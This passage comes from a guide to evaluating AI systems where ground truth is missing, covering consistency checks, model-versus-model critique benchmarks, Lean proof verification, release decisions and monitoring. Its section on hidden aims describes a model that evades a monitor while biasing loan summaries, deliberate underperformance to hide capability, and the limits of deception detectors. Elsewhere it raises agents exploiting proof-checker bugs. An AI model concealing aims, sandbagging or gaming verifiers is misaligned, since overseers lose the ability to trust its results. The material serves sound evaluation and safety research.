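1. Use these records to find out which data faults have appeared since the old labelled cases.
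2. Reproduce the faults in the old cases. If the join now fails for half of customers, erase the activity of a random half of the old ones.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only data that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against their known labels, using the weights.

The researchers tested this on 15 datasets that already contained differences in population, to which they added simulated faults. On the streaming data with missing values, their method missed the true accuracy by 3.0 points on average. Importance weighting missed it by 4.9 points, optimal transport by 6.3, and assuming no change by 13.5. The method had the smallest error in most comparisons, but when values were missing from a set of loan records, for example, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

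Rerunning the test with one fault removed shows how much repairing that fault would help. In a simulated 12-week example, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. An error in how the system recorded payment types mattered more. A large fault in the data may therefore be less urgent to repair than a small one.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main tests, gave the method information on which ones were present. A real system may not record the fault that matters. In the 12-week example, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons.

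### Choosing a method or refusing to give an estimate

The tester should first try to find out why the inputs changed, because the method for estimating accuracy depends on the likely cause. Maintenance records, system logs and conversations with staff can show the cause, which often can't be determined from the unlabelled inputs alone.

| What the tester has good reason to believe | Method | What would make the estimate wrong |
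|---|---|---|
| The right answer for each input is unchanged, and the old data cover the new inputs | Importance weighting by input | A change in the right answers, or a few old cases with very large weights |
| Only the share of each answer has changed | Importance weighting by answer | Ill or healthy patients who look different at the new site |
| The equipment has changed, but the people and labels have not | Thresholded confidence, with separate thresholds for unbalanced classes | Confident errors |
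| The background has changed, but the share of each class has not | Zang and colleagues' matching method | A change in those shares |
| Several neural networks are available, and their agreement follows a line | Agreement-on-the-line | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| Logs show a fault in the data | Reproducing the fault on old cases, then reweighting | Faults that the logs do not show |

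A tester can check the method on an earlier change for which labels exist. If the hospital replaced its X-ray machines two years ago, the tester can hide the labels from after the replacement, estimate the accuracy, and compare the estimate with the accuracy calculated from those labels. The size of the error gives a rough idea of how far to trust the method for a similar change.

A correction based on labelled examples may not be a reliable guide to accuracy when the data change in a different way. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of familiar subtypes to correct an estimate based on confidence, then applied the correction to unfamiliar subtypes. It reduced the average error from 24 to 13 points, but thresholded confidence without the correction did better, at 10 points.

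Running several methods is useful if they rely on different assumptions. If their results differ, the report should include the whole range. Similar results are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the methods use the same model's confidence, and the same confident errors can distort all of their results.

The tester should refuse to give a single estimate in any of these situations:

- The new inputs include an important group that is missing from the old data.
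- The right answers may have changed, for example because doctors have adopted a new definition of a disease.
- Nobody can explain why the inputs changed.
- Plausible assumptions lead to different decisions.

The clinic's alarms are an example of the last problem. If the clinic needs at least half of its alarms to be right, 79% would be acceptable and 32% would not. An average of the two figures would not describe the clinic's alarms under either assumption.

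In such cases, the tester should ask for labels. A random sample of 100 new cases with trusted labels gives accuracy to within about eight percentage points when the true figure is around 80%. That margin is wider than many of the average errors reported for label-free methods, but it holds whatever kind of shift has occurred. Fewer labels can be enough to choose between two specific explanations. Of 20 randomly chosen alarms at the clinic, about 16 would be right under covariate shift and about 6 under label shift. If the tester cannot get even a few labels, the report should state that the accuracy is unknown and give the range that plausible assumptions allow. Monitoring may still detect a change, even when it cannot measure the effect on accuracy.

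## Testing where nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes no expert can supply the right answer and no later record will reveal it in time. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. The published tax rules are an oracle for a payroll program, but there is none for a program that simulates the climate in 2100 or a chess engine that evaluates positions better than any grandmaster.

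Metamorphic testing is the usual way to test a program when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should. Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester has no table to compare it with. The sine of an angle always equals the sine of 180° minus that angle, so the program should give the same figure for 37° and 143°. If it gives 0.602 and 0.611, at least one figure is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the sine of either angle.

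Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the same idea to AI models. Each of their rules pairs a relation P between inputs, which a person can check, with a relation Q between the unknown right answers:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold

The tester searches for inputs that satisfy P but whose outputs break Q. Rules like these are available for many systems:

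| System | Change to the input | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray model | Brighten the image slightly | Same verdict |
| Security checker | Rename a program's variables | Same verdict |
| Bail model | Add a felony to the defendant's record | Bail becomes no more likely |
| Forecaster | Ask about winning a tournament, then about surviving its first round | The second probability is at least as high |

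The rule must hold without exception, or the tester will report faults that are not there. For example, a model could be right to rate a loan applicant as riskier when their salary is higher but their small savings are unchanged, because they may be spending heavily. A tester using the plausible rule that a higher salary never raises risk could wrongly report this as a fault. Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so the tester should ask several times and check whether the average still breaks the rule.

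### A forecaster that contradicts itself

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Whatever the true probability is, at least one figure is off by 7.5 percentage points or more.

The tester can show that the pair is faulty before anyone knows the outcome. A common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then square the distance between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. Taking 7.5 points off each figure gives 52.5% and 47.5%, and this corrected pair always scores better:

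| Total score for the two forecasts | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 0.463 | 0.563 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.451 | 0.551 |

The corrected pair may still be a bad forecast. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always passes this check, and also passes the tournament check, which allows the two probabilities to be equal. A third rule could require that the probabilities of three candidates getting the same job add up to no more than 100%. This forecaster would fail it, because the three answers would total 150%. Combining different types of rules therefore catches more faults, but no set of rules can catch a forecaster whose answers are perfectly consistent but wrong, such as a weather service that publishes another city's forecasts.

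For yes-or-no answers, a consistency check puts an upper limit on a model's accuracy but gives no useful lower limit. Suppose a tester gives an X-ray model 100 images and a slightly brightened copy of each, and the model's answer changes for 20 of them. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of those 20 pairs. The answers in the other 80 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the model's accuracy on the 200 images is somewhere between 10% and 90%.

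### Consistency checks on a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues chose chess because engines already play far better than people, so even experts cannot reliably say whether an engine judged a particular position correctly, though anyone can see who won the game. The rules still guarantee that certain positions are equivalent. For instance, if a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board does not change how good it is for either side.

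The engine tested, Leela Chess Zero, rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The table gives the share of cases in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than 0.1, and the share in which they differed by more than 0.5.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
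| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that let the opponent force checkmate. After that move, the engine's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%.

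Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before giving a rating cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered test positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence that an opponent looking for weaknesses would find few.

The same researchers found cruder contradictions in the language models of 2023. GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history. Those models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly as examples of how to write a consistency check.

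### Models that attack each other's answers

A consistency check needs a rule that someone thought of beforehand. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't, called critique-resilient benchmarking. AI models look for errors, and people judge only the specific mistakes the models allege.

It depends on errors being easier to check than answers. Suppose a model writes a fifty-page proof that relies on n² + n + 41 being a prime number for every whole number n. Few people could vouch for the whole proof. But if another model objects that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the proof contains a mistake. Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a witness. The method works like this:

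1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model tries to find fault with them. If an objection succeeds, the question is discarded, so a model gains nothing by asking something impossible or ambiguous.
3. The other models answer the question. A model that gives up loses to the author.
4. The author either accepts each answer or alleges a specific error, with a witness. It can also object that the answer leaves out steps a checker would need.
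5. The two models may argue about the allegation, for up to five turns each.
6. The models not involved vote on the allegation. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise people decide whether the alleged error is real.
7. The answer wins if the author accepted it or the allegation failed, and the author wins if the allegation succeeded. Disputes that nobody can settle don't count.

A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into scores. If β is a model's strength at answering and θ is the difficulty of a question:

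probability that the answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β − θ)))

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty wins half the time, and one whose strength is 1 higher wins 73% of the time. Nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard, because their difficulty comes from the results.

Marro and colleagues considered a separate score for skill at finding errors, but dropped it because it was not identifiable. When an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake. The recorded result is the same in both cases, so their difficulty score mixes the two.

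#### Results for eight models

The researchers tried the method on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question on each of 44 topics. In total, there were 352 questions and 2,464 answers. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the human part.

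The four strongest models scored close together at the top, and GPT-3.5 came last. The ranking was similar to those from three ordinary mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). Scores calculated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, while predictions based only on the overall win rate were correct for 65%.

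When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, the rankings hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5, which could not have solved most of the problems. This is the most encouraging result, because it suggests that people may be able to judge disputes between models that are better at mathematics than they are. The evidence is still indirect, and none of these models had been trained to win such disputes. A model that had been might learn to make errors that are hard to point to.

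#### What survival proves

An answer is wrong if a person correctly upholds an alleged error. If these critics find no error within their budget, the answer may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues say this explicitly and suggest rechecking old answers with stronger critics as they become available.

Marro and colleagues also looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that could not both be right. GPT-5.4 found 160 such pairs among 3,779 (4.2%), and in each pair the critics had missed at least one wrong answer. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The researchers take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve.

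That is one possible reading, but the check cannot find mistakes that all the leading models share. The vote in step 6 can also miss them, because people never see disputes on which the models all agree. As with any panel of AI judges, people should also rule on a random sample of the unanimous cases.

The method also needs a subject in which mistakes leave evidence that a checker can verify. Mistakes in mathematics and programming mostly do. But an essay on whether a city should build a tram line can be bad advice even if a checker couldn't prove any sentence in it false.

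### Machine-checked proof

A missing reference is almost no problem for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each one. The tester doesn't need to know in advance whether the theorem is true, or to understand why the proof works.

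The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far this can go. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after four checks:

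1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
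4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof. The main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it to the assumptions. One independent checker processed the whole proof in under half an hour.

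The fourth check uses several programs, as a hospital uses several radiologists, because one will probably not repeat another's mistakes. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked. All the checkers could still share a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. To address this, two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

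#### Whether the statement says what was meant

That leaves the first check, which no proof checker can do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. By the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking version in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

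This mistake is harmless in practice, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally covered only values of n that are both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be true because no such values exist. Every checker would correctly accept a proof of it, but that proof would not help prove Fermat's theorem.

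Checking the statement is easy when it is short and uses familiar definitions, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but it can be much harder. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its statement requires reading roughly 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. A mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove, though this argument doesn't cover mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

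People can also assume that the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have thought it did.

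Ordinary software can also meet its specification and still be wrong. A developer might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets that specification too. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. For an X-ray model, the difficulty starts with writing the specification, because nobody can express in logic what pneumonia looks like.

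### Judging research proposals

Some questions are at the opposite extreme from formal proof, because experts struggle to agree on them at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody knows the right answer, because nobody has carried out both projects, so the paper uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the reference.

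Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were grouped by research question. Four researchers scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterward, agreement rose to 68% among preferences that the researchers felt strongly about. Agreement was always measured between researchers from different pairs, which had held separate discussions, so the rise was not just a result of partners persuading each other. Some of the early disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

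To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences, where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other pair of researchers, so the two scores may come from different people. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

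The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and because the researchers tested many models, the top score could be due to luck. Most of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The results show that the models don't yet match the researchers' preferences, but with only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark is too small to rank them.

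This does not necessarily make the models bad judges of research, because TASTE measures agreement with experts, and a model that disagreed with them could in principle be the better judge. Only the results of the projects could show who was right. Because of the filtering, experts' 77% agreement rate applies only to the clearest cases, and they would agree less often on proposals in general.

Some parts of research produce results quickly enough to score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model chose the experiments and interpreted them, while a separate coding agent ran them. The score was how much computing the model needed to reach a given result, so no one had to judge whether the experiments were well chosen. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

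Choosing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, so this doesn't contradict TASTE. But it shows that a tester should look for a measurable outcome before settling for a vote. If there is no measurable outcome, it helps to do what Baig and colleagues did: have the experts talk, record how confident they are, and report both the model's score and how often the experts agree with one another.

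### Looking for hidden aims

An AI model might have aims that its developers did not intend, and it might conceal them during testing. Researchers are trying to build detectors for this kind of deception, some of which examine the model's internal workings. To measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they need examples of models known to be deceiving someone and models known not to be. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the most important kind of these examples does not yet exist.

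Researchers studying strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, found three main reasons why it is hard to label.

Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of phrasing, with no more of a plan to mislead than an opossum has when it plays dead. Its summaries would look the same in either case.

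The model may also be role-playing. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction. When the researchers asked several Google models about MASK's scenarios, most of the models judged most of the scenarios to be much less realistic than instructions from real products.

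Finally, an instruction may change what the model treats as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. If the instruction changed the model's beliefs about itself, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. By contrast, models given MASK's roles almost always dropped them when told to stop role-playing.

A simple labelling rule can go wrong. An early version of one dataset included a question about viruses, along with a statement that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon. The rule labelled a wrong answer as deceptive if the model could normally answer correctly. But Gemma 3, a Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, so it probably wasn't trying to deceive them.

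#### Partial substitutes for labels

One substitute for ground truth is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a model writes out a plan to mislead its user, its answer is fairly clearly deceptive. But suppose that of 100 deceptive answers, 60 come with a written plan and 40 do not. A detector that only recognises written plans would miss all 40, yet it would get a perfect score against labels based on the chain of thought, because those 40 answers would be labelled honest. Smith and colleagues think such labels are sound for the models of 2025, but may fail for later models that can deceive without writing the plan down.

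Researchers can also train a model to deceive and then test whether the detector catches it. They then know why the model lies, but a model trained to lie whenever a certain phrase appears may work quite differently from one that came to lie without being trained to.

The most promising approach resembles metamorphic testing. The tester changes what the other party knows and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it. A poker player who bluffs deliberately would stop if the opponent could see the cards, but one who bluffs by reflex would continue. Each test takes careful work and provides evidence about only one behaviour in one model, so building a dataset this way is slow.

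#### What a clean result is worth

Without labelled examples, nobody can say how much a clean test result should reassure them. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden aim and that the test never flags a model without one. If the test catches 90% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls to about 9%. Models that recognise when they are being tested make a catch rate as low as 10% harder to rule out.

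This problem affects real safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the way the current models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Several lines of evidence are better than one, but they can share a weakness. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the company would have detected a hidden aim in one of them, and that depends on much the same methods it uses to assess the current models.

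METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

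The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so METR did not test the models for this purpose. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to safeguards and to evidence about the models' aims. Capability is easier to test because a model either completes a task or doesn't, although a model with hidden aims might fail on purpose. The argument from low capability also gets weaker as models become more capable.

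## Deciding on release and monitoring the system in use

Somebody has to decide whether to release a system even when testing has left some of its risks unmeasured. The tester should document each of these risks. An entry for the rural clinic's X-ray model might look like this:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model misses pneumonia in children |
| Why nobody has measured it | There are no labelled images of children |
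| What is known | Accuracy on children could be anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| What would settle it | Trusted labels for 200 children with pneumonia and 200 without |
| Decision | Do not use the model on patients under 16 |
| Who decided, and when to look again | The clinic's medical director, in six months |

The entry gives a range because a rating such as "low" would be a guess. In its *Measure* guidance, NIST asks organisations to keep such records, set acceptable limits for the system's performance, plan what to do if performance falls outside them, and compare performance before and after release. NIST also asks that people who did not build the system take part in regular assessments.

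### Setting the limits before seeing the results

The team should set the limits for release before the test, because once it sees the score it can persuade itself that the score is good enough. Current practice is a sensible starting point. If the clinic's nurses now recognise 80% of pneumonia cases without the model, the clinic might require the model to catch at least 80%.

The limit should apply to the lower end of the margin of error. Suppose the model catches 45 of 50 ill patients. That is 90%, but the true figure could be as low as 78%, so the model fails. If it catches 180 of 200, the score is still 90%, but the lower end rises to about 85% and the model passes. With pneumonia in 5% of patients, finding 200 ill patients means labelling about 4,000 images. A clinic that cannot label that many has several options besides a full release.

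| What the evidence looks like | Decision |
|---|---|
| The system meets every limit on cases like those it will meet in use | Release it and monitor it |
| The evidence is good for some cases and missing for others | Narrow the use |
| The system makes too many errors alone, but a person can check each output against other evidence | Keep a person deciding |
| The good results all come from somewhere else | Run the system silently alongside current practice |
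| Errors would do serious harm, and nobody would notice them in time | Do not release it |

If the clinic narrows the use, the software itself should reject images of children, because busy staff may forget the rule.

Keeping a person in charge helps only with errors that the person sees. Per 1,000 patients, the model raises 140 alarms, of which 95 are false, and misses 5 ill patients. A nurse who reviews only the alarms can correct the false ones but will not see the 5 missed patients. People may also defer to the system, as the experienced radiologists in the mammography study did. The clinic should therefore test the nurse and the model together and compare their results with those of the nurse working alone.

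A clinic that takes 2,000 X-rays a month would see about 200 patients with pneumonia in a two-month silent run, all from its own population and X-rayed on its own machines. The clinic would still need trusted labels for these patients, and a silent run cannot show how staff will react to the alarms.

Refusing to release a system can also do harm if current practice is poor. A clinic with no radiologist may do better with a mediocre model than with none, provided the clinic knows roughly how accurate the model is.

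### What an evaluation report should say about its reference

The person deciding on release often has only a report from the developer or an outside tester. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for such reports, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The format covers the test's design, the preparations, the run, later access to the data, and publication. Several items directly concern the reference, including the evidence that the test measures what it is meant to, how the testers scored the answers and checked the scoring, and whether the model could have seen the test cases in training.

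The format also requires a statement of exactly what each score measures. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5 achieved an accuracy of 0.994 on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, one version of the MATH benchmark. Shortening this to "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" makes it sound like a result for the whole benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that few reports come close to meeting it. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items the researchers looked for. The researchers filled in the benchmark records automatically from public sources, so some of the gaps may be details their software missed.

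Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. A buyer who sees a single score therefore has little reason to assume another tester would get the same one.

For a system without ground truth, the report needs a fuller account of the reference. For the X-ray model it might say (the details are invented):

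- **Source:** the majority verdict of three radiologists, who worked separately, saw each patient's earlier images and did not see the model's output.
- **Agreement:** all three agreed on 82% of images. The model's score is given separately for these and for the rest.
- **Known errors:** laboratory tests, available for 60 patients, contradicted the panel in 5 cases.
- **Possible shared errors:** other radiologists labelled the training images, so the model may have learned mistakes that the panel also makes.
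- **Effect on the score:** sensitivity is 90% against the panel, and between 84% and 94% under plausible assumptions about the panel's errors.
- **Gaps:** the test included no children.

### NIST's draft framework for designing an evaluation

In August 2026 NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a method for planning an evaluation from start to finish. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own "TEVV-Athlon" from tests (which NIST calls "Events") and tools that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure.

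Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". For the clinic, the first stage might produce the question "Can a nurse safely send home an adult whom the model clears?" The clinic could not answer this from the hospital's AUROC, even if it was high. In the remaining stages, the clinic would choose its measures and build the tests, run them, and work out what the results mean for the question.

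The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, NIST warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. NIST therefore recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. Marks suggests that managers ask what an evaluation did not test before they rely on it.

The framework helps an organisation ask the right question, but the tester still has to choose the reference and limits. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

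### A monitoring procedure

Even a good release decision goes out of date as patients, equipment and software change. A basic monitoring plan has seven parts:

1. Log every input and output, with the time, the model version and its settings. Record who saw the output and what they did next, because their actions can change the outcome.
2. Compare recent inputs and outputs with those from the test period, and look for drift, the usual name for distribution shift that develops during use.
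3. Every week, draw a random sample from all cases, including those that nobody flagged, and get trusted labels for them.
4. When late outcomes arrive, attach them to the logged cases. Score only cases old enough to have an outcome.
5. Regularly run the system on a fixed set of cases with trusted labels.
6. Decide in advance which results will lead to an investigation, a restriction or a shutdown, and who has the authority to act.
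7. Keep a way back, such as the previous model version or the old procedure, and practise using it.

The cases in the fixed set never change, so a new score on them means that the system has changed, perhaps because a vendor updated it without notice. Scores on the random sample also reflect changes in the patients and in the right answers.

| Score on the fixed set | Errors in the random sample | Likely explanation |
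|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rising | The cases or the right answers have changed |
| Falling | Rising | The system has changed |
| Falling | Unchanged | The system has changed, but mainly on cases that are now rare |

Developers should not see the fixed set. If an AI judge does part of the labelling, the tester should run the judge on a fixed set as well.

Every trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose the clinic audits 100 random cases a month and expects 10 errors.

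| Investigate if the audit finds at least | Chance of a false alarm during a year | Chance of noticing within a month that the error rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 errors | 39% | 87% |
| 18 errors | 11% | 73% |

If an investigation takes only an afternoon, the lower trigger is better. If a failure could kill someone, a single case should be enough to start an investigation.

Returning to the process used before the AI system takes money and planning. If the clinic used to send its X-rays to a radiologist in the city and has let that contract lapse, it cannot start sending them there again immediately.

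### How many random cases to audit

Testers often want to show that a serious failure is rare. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. As a rule of thumb, if no failures are found, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases.

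Finding a few failures raises the limit:

| Failures in 300 random cases | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the number of cases. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, so a failure rate just under 1% would mean up to 10,000 faulty notes a week.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they catch a third of omissions, roughly the rate physicians achieved with AI-drafted messages, finding none in 300 notes shows only that fewer than about 3% of notes contain an omission.

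The upper limit on the error rate is higher for any smaller group in the sample. If 60 of the 300 patients are over 80 and the model makes no errors on them, its error rate in that age group could still be almost 5%. If the clinic collects its 300 cases at 25 a week, the result is an average over twelve weeks, and a fault that began in the final week could have affected at most 25 cases.

### Why auditing only flagged cases misleads

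An audit of flagged cases shows how often the flags are right but not how many faulty cases they miss, even if it seems an efficient use of the auditors' time. Suppose an AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes, an automatic checker flags 200 of them, and reviewers find that 120 of the 200 are faulty. The other 9,800 notes might contain 20 faulty ones or 294.

| | Few hidden faults | Many hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
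| Faulty notes among the 200 flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Faulty notes among the 9,800 others | 20 | 294 |
| True failure rate | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Faults expected in 300 random unflagged notes | 0.6 | 9 |

The flagged notes look the same in both columns. The audit results may even improve as the system gets worse, because the number of flagged faults falls if the scribe starts to make errors that the checker cannot detect.

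Complaints have the same weakness, since people complain only about errors they notice. A patient whom the model wrongly cleared may never learn of the error.

Auditors can still look more closely at flagged cases as long as they also sample the others and weight the two results by their shares:

failure rate = (share flagged × failure rate among flagged) + (share not flagged × failure rate among the rest)

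If 2% of notes are flagged, and 60 of 100 sampled flagged notes and 9 of 300 sampled unflagged notes are faulty, the estimated overall fault rate is (2% × 60%) + (98% × 3%), or 4.1%. With samples of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged notes, so labelling more of those would help most.

### Why drift alarms say little about accuracy

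Most drift alarms measure how far the inputs have moved from the old data. Accuracy depends on whether they have moved to cases that the model gets wrong, and on whether the right answers have stayed the same. Suppose the X-ray model is 90% accurate when one of three changes happens:

| Change | Effect on the inputs | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A new machine saves larger files, which the software shrinks before the model sees them | Every file changes | 90% |
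| Children, on whom the model is 40% accurate, become 3% of patients | Small | 88.5% |
| Doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia that changes the right answer for 8% of images | None | As low as 82% |

An alarm based on the files would react most strongly to the harmless change and not at all to the worst one. In a busy service, an alarm based on statistical significance will also go off too often.

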